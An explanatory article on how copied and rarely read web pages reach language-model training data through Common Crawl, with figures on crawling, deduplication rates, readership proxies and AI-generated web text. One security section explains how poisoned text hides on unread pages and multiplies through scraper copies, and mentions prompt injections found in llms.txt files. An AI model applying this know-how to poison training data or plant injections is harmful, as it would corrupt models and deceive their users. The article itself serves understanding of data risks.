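# Copied and Unread Web Pages in Language-Model Training Data

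## What is copied or unread web text, and how does it enter a training set?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it, adjusting it until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, about three quarters of an English word on average. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any passage but, as Baack explains in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), does not reliably follow instructions. A later round of training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Pretraining takes far more text than people could write, label or review by hand, and developers get most of it from the web.

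The usual source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages and gives the archive away. Common Crawl says it holds over 300 billion pages. It publishes them in roughly monthly snapshots, and the October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. More than 80% of the tokens in the training data for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from this archive, according to Baack in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list nine corpora that start from it, including C4, The Pile and FineWeb. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and the leading companies now disclose little about their pretraining data. Outsiders can inspect Common Crawl, and it is probably a fair guide to the rest of the data, though nobody outside those companies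 can check.

### Copied text and unread pages

Suppose a hobbyist writes a forum answer about descaling an espresso machine, and twelve people read it. Three scraper sites then copy it. Scraper sites automatically collect text from many other sites and republish it, often altered or without credit. The post is now on four public pages. If Common Crawl fetches those pages over ten snapshots, its archive gains up to forty records of the same text.

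Two of the scrapers reprint the post word for word, so their versions are exact copies. The third cuts the last paragraph and adds an advertisement, so its version is a near-duplicate, a document that shares most but not all of its text with another. A program can detect both kinds of copy by comparing the texts, but the comparison does not show who had permission. In licensed syndication, for example, a newspaper might pay a news agency for its reports and print them unchanged, but a scraper that copies the same report without permission publishes identical text. A mirror republishes another site's pages in full, usually automatically and sometimes with the owner's permission, as with the many mirrors of free software documentation.

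A low-audience page is a public page with few or no human readers, whatever its quality. "Unread" is a looser word for the same thing. There is no standard cut-off, but a page with twelve readers would fall below any sensible one.

"Copied" describes a text, while "unread" describes the audience of a page. Either can occur without the other:

| | Many readers | Few or no readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied** | A news agency's report that hundreds of newspapers carry under licence | The forum post and its three scraper copies |
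| **Not copied** | A railway's page of this weekend's line closures | A village council's minutes, on the council's own site and nowhere else |

The same text can be read on one page and unread on another. A news agency report, for example, may have a million readers on a newspaper's front page and none on an abandoned site that scraped it. Adding the share of copied text to the share of unread pages wouldn't give a meaningful total, because pages that are both copied and unread, such as scraped copies of a forum post, would count twice.

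### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Text goes through five stages between the forum and the model: crawling, text extraction, filtering, deduplication and mixing. The last four stages can only use what the crawler collected.

Common Crawl's crawler draws on a database of known addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023. Nobody has to submit a page, and Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains to site owners that the crawler may have followed a link from another site. Nagel (2023), a Common Crawl engineer, lists three sources of addresses in *Common Crawl*. About 4 billion are links from the preceding crawl, 1.5 billion come from a quick preliminary crawl that starts at some 40 million home pages, and 4 billion come from sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Sitemaps alone would not be enough, since Nagel told Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage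 of the web is contained in common crawl?*, that they supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawler reached more than 30 million.

With billions more addresses than it can fetch in a month, the crawler needs a ranking. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain lies to all the others in the network of links. For a domain x,

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x),

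where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links straight to x adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing. It makes no difference how important the linking domain is. PageRank, Google's well-known measure, gives more weight to links from important pages, and Nagel considers it easier for link spam to distort.

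A domain's rank limits how many of its addresses the crawler can fetch. In 2022 the limit was 35 million for each of the top domains and 1,000 for each domain that ranked below 64 million or was new to the crawler. Limits for the domains in between followed a logarithmic scale. Within these limits, the crawler prioritizes addresses that are new or that it has not fetched for a while.

So whether the forum post is crawled depends heavily on the site that hosts it. A small independent forum can place up to 1,000 pages in a crawl. A big blogging platform has a far larger page limit, because Common Crawl computes centrality for whole domains and then applies the score to their pages. An answer with twelve readers can be included because other people linked to other parts of the site. A low rank limits how many of an obscure site's pages are crawled but doesn't exclude the site. Common Crawl cautions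 that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts, since the crawler obeys site owners' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

Common Crawl cares about what a lower threshold would bring in. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and collect "more junk". Staff also intervene manually against link spam, meaning clusters of machine-made sites that link to one another. In October 2017 the crawler fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 domains in one such cluster, 1.5% of that crawl, before the team limited subdomains. Otherwise Common Crawl avoids judging content, because it believes that a researcher who studies hate speech, for example, needs the hate speech left in. In the exchange with Behrendt, a colleague asked whether an unpopular YouTube video in the crawl mattered, and Nagel thought near-duplicates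 were a more serious problem.

Site owners can keep the crawler out with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. The New York Times and Facebook both block the crawler from most or all of their pages this way. Some owners block it without knowing. Burns (2026) warns in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* that the networks that deliver websites now often refuse AI crawlers by default, and Search Engine Journal reports that Cloudflare does so for domains that joined after July 2025. When other sites have copied a page, blocking can keep out the original but not the copies. If the forum blocks the crawler and the three scrapers do not, the post still reaches the archive, but only under the scrapers' addresses.

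The way the crawler fetches a page can have a similar effect. It downloads the raw HTML file and never runs the scripts inside it. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl told Nayak (2025), in *Inquiry Regarding Web Crawling Practices and Access Permissions*, that it also does not log in or send cookies, and that it cannot detect a paywall that depends on scripts. Many sites now assemble their pages in the reader's browser. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh pointed out to Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, that the crawler records only the first response for such a page, which is often very different from what a visitor sees. The crawler would therefore save a nearly empty page from a forum that loads its posts by script, but a complete copy of the same post from a scraper that serves it as plain HTML.

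The crawler does not receive a count of a page's readers. Visitor numbers stay in the site's own server logs and analytics accounts. The index that accompanies each snapshot has a row for every page. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, lists the index's contents as host, language, file type, fetch status and a pointer to the stored page, and says that the number of captures does not measure popularity. Links are the only substitute for reader counts, but people link to many pages that few of them read.

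The count is "up to forty" because the crawler may not capture all four pages in every snapshot. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million came from new addresses, so about 77% came from addresses the crawler had visited before. But Common Crawl (2026) also explains that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that hardly change, such as forum threads where people have stopped posting. Paris and colleagues fitted a model to the crawls of 2020 to 2025 in which about 40% of domains form a persistent core that every crawl includes, while the rest appear in some crawls and not others. Even a core domain may contribute different pages each time. If each of the four pages had an even chance of capture in each snapshot, the archive would hold about twenty records. Redirects cause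 a few addresses to appear twice within one crawl, but Nagel, answering Stegrell (2023) in *Mixture of questions*, put those at about 0.5%, too few to matter here.

### From the archive to the training mix

Text extraction reduces each record to its words. Common Crawl supplies plain text, but it still contains menus, headers and footers. Hugging Face built its FineWeb corpus, which is unusually well documented, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. It found the supplied text poorly suited to pretraining and extracted its own from the raw HTML, which took considerable computing power. The extraction method also affects how closely copies match. Each scraper surrounds the forum post with its own menus and links, and if those stay in, the extracted documents are only near-duplicates even though the post is identical.

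Filtering then discards most of what builders consider useless or harmful. According to Baack, builders commonly keep only one language, drop pages that contain words from a blocklist, keep only lines that end in punctuation, or train a classifier to recognise text that resembles a trusted sample. For Pile-CC, the research group EleutherAI took its sample from pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. This is about as close as a typical filter comes to measuring readership, but the upvotes only select the sample, and the classifier then scores pages on wording alone. A clear, well-written answer with twelve readers can pass, and its exact copies will tend to pass too, while the version with the advertisement in the middle may not.

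Deduplication means finding repeated text in a corpus and removing or reweighting it. Some methods look for exact matches, while others, such as MinHash, use short numerical fingerprints to estimate how much two documents overlap. Documents that a method treats as copies of one another form a duplicate cluster, and the builder usually keeps one document from each cluster. Hugging Face says the causes of repetition include mirrors, aggregators, and crawlers, which can reach the same page through different links.

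The number of copies that remain depends on whether the builder compares pages across all snapshots or only within each one. The FineWeb team first removed copies across all its snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens. It then tried removing them within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion, and it kept this larger version because models trained on it did better. The first procedure would reduce the forum post from forty records to one, while the second would leave ten, one for each snapshot. These counts assume that the method matches every copy. If it misses the third scraper's altered version, they double to two and twenty. A remaining record may also carry a scraper's address instead of the forum's, because comparing texts does not show who published first.

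Mixing is the last stage. Builders combine the filtered crawl with smaller collections that they chose deliberately, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and out-of-copyright books, and decide how much of each the model will train on. A run that uses the whole crawl portion meets every surviving record. A run that samples from it may miss the post altogether, and here the number of copies matters a good deal. If the run draws a fraction f of the records at random and n records of the post survive, the chance that it meets the post at least once is

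1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

When f is 5%, a single record has a 5% chance, ten records have about a 40% chance, and forty have about an 87% chance. Hugging Face simulated the same effect with a deliberately extreme case, in which every document appeared 100 times in 20 trillion tokens. A sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeats. In a sample of 1 trillion, most documents appeared up to 8 times and a few up to 16.

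### Why this matters for security

Data poisoning is the placing of text in training data in order to change how the trained model behaves. Planted text is more likely to survive on a page with no visitors, because nobody is there to notice it and complain or delete it. No later stage reliably makes up for the missing reader, since Common Crawl leaves judgements about content to its users, who filter by machine because the corpus is too big to read. Scrapers may also copy the text to several domains, where the original site's owner can't remove it, and every version that deduplication misses goes into training as a separate document. Poisoning experiments suggest that a few hundred documents are enough to change a model, which is a small amount of text to hide among billions of pages. Some people already target models through files that humans have little reason to open. Common Crawl analysed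 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners publish for language models, and found a few that contained prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack any model that reads them.

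## How much of the crawled web is copied text?

Most of Common Crawl's archive is repetition. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, describes a training corpus built from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. Filtering left 38.7 billion English pages, two-thirds of which were surplus exact copies of other pages in the collection. Much of this repetition arose because the crawler revisited the same pages, not because sites copied one another. The rate is lower within a single snapshot, where on average about a quarter of filtered pages are surplus exact copies, and a little under half of filtered text is surplus if near-duplicates are included. That surplus text includes a great deal of standard wording, such as terms and conditions.

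### Early measurements

Fetterly and colleagues estimated that 30% of web pages are near-duplicates, according to *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021). Their estimate is older than today's language models.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measured duplication in training corpora in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They counted two documents as near-duplicates if a fingerprint comparison flagged the pair and their edit similarity exceeded 0.8, which means roughly that changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other. By that test, 3.04% of the documents in C4 had a near-duplicate in the corpus, compared with 13.63% in RealNews, a collection of news articles from Common Crawl, and 0.39% in English Wikipedia. Most of C4's clusters of near-duplicates (1.8 million) were pairs, but 280 held more than 5,000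 documents each, and one held 250,933. Repeated passages were more common than repeated documents. Strings of 50 tokens that occurred more than once accounted for 7.18% of C4's tokens and 19.4% of RealNews's.

These rates are low partly because Lee's team measured datasets that had already been cleaned. C4 comes from a single snapshot, and its makers had deleted repeated paragraphs. The makers of RealNews had removed any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another, and both groups had removed repeated web addresses.

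Two later papers found plenty of repetition in other corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that 139 million documents in The Pile fell into 64.6 million clusters of identical texts, so about 74 million were surplus copies. The Pile mixes web pages with books, papers and other collections, so the figure doesn't describe the web alone. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that, after filtering, the data still contained search-engine placeholder text repeated across websites, and licences that differed only in the names.

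### Recent corpora

Builders now start from many more snapshots and often report how much each step removes. The Olmo team looked for identical text, first within each snapshot and then across all of them. They then looked for near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.80. Jaccard similarity is the number of short word sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. Together these steps reduced the number of pages from 38.7 billion to 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14% of the remaining text.

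*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that FineWeb had 36 trillion tokens after filtering and before any deduplication. Removing duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens, a loss of 44%, while removing them across all 96 snapshots left 4 trillion, a loss of 89%.

*TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) matched near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 curated collections at once. Its technical notes on Hugging Face list 48.83 billion documents at the start but give no removal rate for this global step. After the step, 4.83 trillion tokens of crawled text remained, not far from FineWeb's 4 trillion. A decade of Common Crawl therefore probably holds around four or five trillion tokens of distinct text, at least by similar filters and thresholds.

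*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, removed identical copies before quality filtering, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. After filtering, it removed near-duplicates, and then another 19.4% with a method that compares meaning instead of wording.

Smaller corpora vary even more. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) covers about a million Somali documents, and *From Zero to Hero* (2026) covers 5.8 million Armenian ones. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of about 150 German academic domains for *RefinedGAW*.

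| Source | Unit and scope | Rule for a match | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, C4 | Documents, one snapshot, partly deduplicated already | Edit similarity above 0.8 | 3.04% have a copy |
| Lee and colleagues, RealNews | Documents, partly deduplicated already | Edit similarity above 0.8 | 13.63% have a copy |
| *Olmo 3* | Filtered pages, within each snapshot | Identical text | 24% removed |
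| *Olmo 3* | Filtered pages, across 104 snapshots | Identical text | 67% removed |
| *Olmo 3* | Pages left after that, in 32 separate parts | Jaccard 0.80 | 23–24% removed |
| Penedo and colleagues | Filtered tokens, within each snapshot | About 75% similar | 44% removed |
| Penedo and colleagues | Filtered tokens, across 96 snapshots | About 75% similar | 89% removed |
| TxT360 notes on Hugging Face | Filtered documents, local pass only | Identical text | 17% removed |
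| Li and colleagues | Documents before quality filtering, 2013–2024 | Identical text | 77.6% removed |
| Li and colleagues | Documents after filtering | Near-duplicate | 65.8% removed |
| *SomaliWeb v1* | Documents | Jaccard 0.80 | 10.6% removed |
| *From Zero to Hero* | Documents | Jaccard 0.72 | 22.4% removed |
| Idahl and colleagues | Extracted web pages, across 26 crawls | Identical text | 86% removed |

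### Why the figures differ

The forum post and its three scraper copies can produce almost any of the higher rates. Of the forty records, ten are records of the original post, twenty are of the two word-for-word copies, and ten are of the copy with the advertisement.

| Method | Records left | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Match identical text, each snapshot separately | 20 | 50% |
| Match near-duplicates, each snapshot separately | 10 | 75% |
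| Keep one record per address, all snapshots | 4 | 90% |
| Match identical text, all snapshots | 2 | 95% |
| Match near-duplicates, all snapshots | 1 | 97.5% |

Lee's team reported the share of documents that have a copy somewhere, which would be 100% for the forty records. In real corpora, too, this share is much larger than the share of documents removed as duplicates. In the Somali corpus, 18% of documents belonged to a duplicate cluster, but deduplication removed only 10.6% because it kept one document from each cluster.

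The share of pages removed depends heavily on how much of the crawl is searched together. Olmo's search for identical text removed 67% of filtered pages and TxT360's removed 17%, although the two teams drew on a similar number of snapshots. The TxT360 notes describe that pass as local, so it presumably left many copies for the global step to find. Olmo's search for near-duplicates was also limited, because the team split 12.7 billion pages into 32 parts and searched each part separately. If the split was random, any two copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part, and forty near-duplicates would shrink to about 23 instead of one. That may explain much of the gap between Olmo's 23–24% and CuraWeb's 65.8%. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes a related problem in corpora whose builders clean each source separately, where text that occurs in two sources stays in both.

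When copied pages are shorter or longer than the rest, the copied share of documents differs from the copied share of tokens. For example, if a crawl contains 40 copies of a 200-word forum record and one original 10,000-word manual, the 39 surplus copies make up 95% of the documents but only 43% of the words.

Quality filtering can raise or lower the share of text removed as identical. If a filter discards the forum post's version with the advertisement, thirty identical records remain, and matching identical text within each snapshot removes 67% of them instead of 50%. In the real corpora, the share was lower after filtering. Li's team removed 77.6% as identical before quality filtering, while the Olmo team removed 67% afterwards, from roughly the same years. Filters may remove heavily copied pages more often than others, but the teams also used different filters and language cut-offs, so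 the comparison is only suggestive.

Finally, the duplication rate depends partly on how often the crawler revisited the same pages. In the German academic crawls, 82% of PDF captures were byte-for-byte copies of another capture. The Allen Institute started instead with 238 million unique PDFs. It later searched 160 million of them for near-duplicates and removed 2.3%.

### Where the copies come from

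Much of the copied text comes from repeated crawls of the same page. *CCAligned* (2019) kept one document per address across 68 snapshots, which cut 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion, an average of 5.7 records per address. Repetition can be high even without scraper sites. The crawler for the German academic corpus stayed within the institutions' own domains but still collected about seven records for each distinct text. Only 32% of the texts appeared in more than one crawl, so the repetition was uneven.

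Repeated crawls of a page do not always produce exact copies. Adar and colleagues, whose work is summarised in the 2021 study of content extraction, crawled 55,000 addresses repeatedly over five weeks and found that two-thirds of the pages changed, mostly in trivial ways. The TxT360 notes show a staff list that grew over the years, producing a series of near-duplicates. Some pages change so much that text matching misses them. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) matched texts within snapshots and between neighbouring ones, then dropped repeated addresses within each year, and the second step still cut 5.4 billion documents to 3.9 billion.

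One page can also have several addresses, for example a printer-friendly version or a link with a tracking code. Redirects add a few repeats, though *Can Common Crawl reliably track persistent identifier (PID) use over time?* (2018) found that Common Crawl had become much better at catching them between 2014 and 2017. In the German corpus, when a text appeared in a crawl, the crawler had captured it more than once 31% of the time. Idahl's team attributes these repeats, all within a small set of institutional sites, to repeated retrieval or to different addresses with identical text.

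Pages made from a template share most of their text and differ in a few details. A travel site in C4 had one page for flights from Halifax to Basel and a nearly identical one for Maui to Dubrovnik. Lee's team judged that much of the near-duplicate text in C4 was machine-generated from templates, and also found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that appeared 61,036 times. The largest clusters of near-duplicates are mostly templates. In TxT360, where some clusters reached a million documents, those with 1,000 or more tended to be terms and conditions, warnings and disclaimers. Li's team found clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, including tax calculators for different jurisdictions. Zyphra, an AI company, reports that large clusters in two other corpora usually held repeated advertisements and licence agreements.

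Syndication is easiest to see in news. Lee's team found that many of the near-duplicates in RealNews were the same article on several news sites. The 13.63% near-duplicate rate probably understates how common this was, because articles with matching openings had already been removed from the corpus. The same recipe removed 22.4% of the Armenian corpus but 0.9% of a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. The Armenian corpus's builders attribute the difference to the Armenian news ecosystem. Outlets reprinting one another would explain it well, but the two rates don't distinguish this from repeats within one outlet.

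Dataset builders often mention mirrors and scraper sites but rarely count them. *Olmo 3* gives the example of documents that appear on several domains with only their headers or footers changed, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) mentions well-regarded articles that users repost on other sites. Any count of copies across sites would also include licensed syndication.

### How much could come from mirrors and scrapers

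None of these studies reports the share of copies that automated mirrors or scrapers produced. The combined rates for all snapshots don't determine that share, because the result depends on which kind of copy is removed first. The forum post has 39 surplus records. If a builder first keeps one record per address, 36 of them are removed as repeated crawls, which leaves only 3 to attribute to scrapers. If the builder first matches text within each snapshot, 30 are removed as copies between sites, and the other 9 are repeated crawls. A single snapshot avoids this ambiguity, since it has four records of the post and three of them are from scrapers.

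Rates within snapshots therefore give a rough ceiling. A recent snapshot seldom holds the same address twice, so nearly all its copies are at different addresses. By the Olmo figures, word-for-word mirror pages could make up at most 24% of filtered English pages. By the FineWeb figures, mirrors and lightly altered copies together could make up at most 44% of filtered English tokens. Both figures are averages over a decade, and older crawls may have higher rates. Token counts from Penedo's team imply a rate of about 60% for a snapshot from late 2013.

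We can also estimate a minimum for copying between addresses, though not between sites. Penedo's team took the 20 trillion tokens left after removing duplicates within each snapshot and kept one document per address, which left 5.6 trillion. But the search across all snapshots had found only about 4 trillion tokens of distinct text in the whole collection. So at least 1.6 trillion of the 5.6 trillion, or 29%, should be text that also exists at another address, in a different snapshot. Some of these copies will be pages that moved within their own site, and others will be templates.

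The share for mirrors and scrapers must be below the ceilings, since templates, syndicated articles and alternative addresses also count towards them. It is hard to tell how far below, because researchers have mostly described the biggest clusters, which are full of templates. In C4, about a third of all near-duplicate documents, some 3.6 million out of 11 million, are in clusters of just two, and much less is known about what these pairs contain. A scraper that copies an obscure page once would create such a pair.

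The ceilings also miss some copied pages. If the original site blocks the crawler, a mirror's copy may have no match in the snapshot and count as original text. A scraped page may also count as original if someone has rewritten it heavily enough to fall below the similarity threshold. Because builders usually filter out spam before they search for near-duplicates, scraped pages may be more common in the raw crawl than in the corpora.

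Some dataset builders already have the data to measure this directly. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes storing how many snapshots and how many domains each document appears in. These counts would separate repeated crawls from copies across domains, although someone would still have to sample the cross-domain copies to tell mirrors from licensed reprints. The task is easier for Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. TxT360 includes curated copies of both, and *K2-V2* (2025) explains that when a crawled page matched a curated document, the builders kept the curated one. Counting the crawled pages discarded for this reason, excluding those from the two sites' own domains, would show how many copies of the two sites the crawl contained.

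## How much of it comes from pages that few people read?

Most pages in Common Crawl probably have few readers, but no published study appears to have matched a pretraining corpus to traffic data. Corpora don't include visitor counts, so every estimate depends on a proxy that should rise and fall with readership. The usual proxies are links, votes, panels of web users and visits from search engines. Several studies have matched Common Crawl to its network of links, so there is more evidence on links than on the other proxies.

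### Links

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sorted the domains in each of 71 Common Crawl snapshots into six tiers by PageRank. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of captures. In August 2026 the two lowest tiers held 99% of domains and 70.5% of the pages counted. Examples from those tiers include sites for a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. The top tier, which includes WordPress.org, Yahoo and the Internet Archive, held 2.7% of the pages counted.

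A domain's PageRank can be read as the share of time that someone who followed links at random would spend there. Across all 71 snapshots, the two lowest tiers held 66% of pages and would get 37% of that person's time, while the top tier held 4% of pages and would get 30%. On average, a page in the top tier would get about 13 times as much time as a page in the lowest two. The real gap is probably much wider, because people also arrive through searches, apps and bookmarks, and because the usual form of PageRank gives every domain a minimum score even if nobody links to it.

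A domain's rank does not show whether people read a particular page on it. A pizza restaurant's menu may get more visits than most pages on a university's site despite its low rank, and a LinkedIn profile that only its owner has opened shares the high score of the whole domain. Scoring each page by its own links would not help much, because most pages have few or none from other websites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 65% of Web Pages Have No Backlinks* (2021) reports that Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data, studied a billion pages and found that about 66% had no links from other websites and another 26% had links from three websites or fewer.

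### Votes, panels and search visits

OpenAI built WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, with much the same Reddit rule as the sample for Pile-CC. A page needed a link from a post with at least three karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. This means a few people saw the post and liked it, though they could vote without opening the link. The rule does not help estimate the share of unread pages, because most pages never appear on Reddit. *ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a corpus of 10 billion web pages, likewise says that forum votes probably pick out better pages but cover a limited number of addresses.

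Traffic panels record which pages a sample of people open, and analytics companies scale the results up to the whole population. This works for large sites and fails for small ones. If a panel included one web user in a thousand, the chance that it would register a page with twelve readers, such as the forum post about descaling an espresso machine, would be

1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%.

A page would need about 700 readers for an even chance.

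The best-known figure is from Ahrefs, which found that 96.55% of pages get no visits from Google. *107 SEO Statistics for 2026* (Ong, 2026) still gave that number in June 2026. The study covered about 14 billion pages, a sample Ahrefs describes as quite small and skewed towards better pages. Ahrefs also estimates the visits, since it cannot see other companies' server logs.

A page with no visits from Google can still have readers. Ong's list also gives Google's share of referrals to websites in the United States as 63%, so more than a third of referred visits come from somewhere else. The twelve people who read the forum post may all have been regulars who found it on the forum's front page. Even if a third of the pages without Google visits had a real readership from other sources, about 64% of all pages would still have few or no readers. That is close to the share of pages on low-ranked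 domains, although the two figures describe different collections and may not cover the same pages. Most pages in the crawl therefore seem likely to have few or no readers, but any exact percentage would be a guess. The share of tokens is even harder to estimate, because none of these sources compares the length of read and unread pages.

### Machine-translated text

Some web text has no particular intended reader, and researchers have tried to measure how much by looking for signs of automatic writing, starting with machine translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took sentences from Common Crawl snapshots of 2017 to 2020 and grouped those that were translations of one another. They found 6.4 billion distinct sentences in 90 languages, of which 57.1% belonged to groups that spanned three or more languages.

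The 57.1% figure is a share of translated sentences only. Just 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation, and those figures include the originals. Thompson's team also inferred machine translation from indirect evidence. Sentences in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences in two, and were shorter and more predictable. When the researchers searched for a sample of the English sentences, most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners. The team suspects publishers wrote these in English for advertising revenue and then translated them in bulk. The problem was worst in languages with little text online, where the team concluded that machine translation made up a large fraction of all web content.

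### AI-generated text

Estimates of AI-generated text differ partly because some cover every page in a crawl and others only new pages. Visokay's team estimates that a language model had written or edited text on 24% of all Common Crawl pages in August 2026, and on 32.8% of those in English. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages in July 2026.

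Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, but only Visokay's corrected for its errors. The basic correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

The detector flagged about 1% of Bestvater's pages from before ChatGPT, and nearly all of those flags must be mistakes. In Visokay's tests, it caught about 72% of AI-generated English text. If that rate carries over, Bestvater's 10% becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%, which leaves most of the gap with Visokay's 33%. Some of that gap probably arises because Bestvater's team used Common Crawl's plain text, including menus and footers, while Visokay's extracted the main text and left out very short pages. The teams also set different thresholds for what counted as AI-generated. Visokay's margin of error is under one percentage point either way, much smaller than the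 difference between the studies, so a range of 13% to 33% for English pages is safer than either figure.

The shares are higher for new text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. They checked their detector on 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length band, but even a perfect score on 20 human texts is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%. The detector also flagged almost no websites from before ChatGPT's release, which is better evidence that it rarely mislabels human text.

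In a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater's team also arrived at 35%, for pages published since ChatGPT's release. But as Pew points out, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and dated pages are not a random subset. The match with Dolezal's figure may be partly coincidence, because Dolezal's figure covers new websites in 2025, while Pew's covers nearly four years of pages.

Graphite, a marketing agency, looked only at articles and lists. It found that AI-generated articles reached 48% of new English articles within two years of ChatGPT's release and have stayed at around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite's earlier study used a single detector with a 4.2% false positive rate and a 0.6% false negative rate. The newer study averages the results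 of three detectors. GPTZero, which makes one of them, puts their error rates below 2%.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites by testing 15 pages from each. Among sites that Common Crawl first archived in early 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-written. Their method wrongly flags only 0.12% of human-written sites, but it misses much recent AI text. It caught none of the 67 sites they generated with Wix's website builder in September 2026, and none of their test sites from GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The true share is therefore higher. The measured share was 25.0% in early 2025, and the drop since then probably reflects better language models rather than a return to human writing.

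| Study | Share of what | AI-generated or AI-edited | Detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl pages with enough text, August 2026 | 24% | Main detector misses about 28% of AI text in English and 64% in other languages; estimate corrects for this |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English Common Crawl pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1% false positives; no correction for misses |
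| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | As above |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% | None on texts over 50 words, in a very small test |
| Axios, on Graphite | New English articles, since early 2025 | About 50%, AI-generated only | Below 2% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9%, mostly machine-written sites only | 0.12% false positives; misses many sites from the newest models |

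Some of this text is clearly not meant for human readers. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical sites that carried no advertisements and all linked to customers of a Russian network that sells links to improve search rankings. The articles on these sites exist to influence a ranking algorithm. Another 18 sites, each on a single narrow subject such as eggs, shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts.

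Yet AI-generated pages can have plenty of readers. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing and found that mostly machine-written sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for the rest. Many belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, whose customers presumably read them. Graphite found a bigger difference on Google, where only 14% of ranking articles were AI-generated and these tended to rank lower, although articles that already rank may simply be older. Visokay found AI text in 27.5% of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the highest, which also suggests some connection with low readership. But the link is too weak to estimate the share of unread pages from the share of AI-generated ones. Most pages in the lowest tier have no AI text, and human-written pages, such as a village council's minutes, can also go unread.

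### Do quality filters favour pages that people read?

Builders discard most of the crawl, so the unread share of a finished corpus may differ from the raw archive's. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tested ten of the classifiers that builders use on 3 million documents from about 530,000 hosts. A host is a single site name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The correlation between a host's centrality (how well linked it is) and its median score ranged from about −0.1 to +0.2, depending on the classifier, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Well-linked hosts therefore have at most a slight advantage.

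Ostendorff also simulated a crawl that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. Visiting the most central hosts first collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting hosts at random. If each host's share of high-scoring pages had been known in advance, visiting the best hosts first would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. Language explains some of the weak relation between centrality and scores. The classifier from *DataComp-LM*, a project that compares ways of selecting training data, scores non-English hosts far above English ones. This makes the overall correlation between its scores and centrality negative, even though the correlation among English hosts is slightly positive. About half of the variation in scores is between pages on the same host, so a filter will often keep one page of a site and drop another.

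Individual pages show the same pattern. Ostendorff cites *Craw4LLM* (2025), which reports a correlation of −0.11 between the number of links to a page and the page's quality score.

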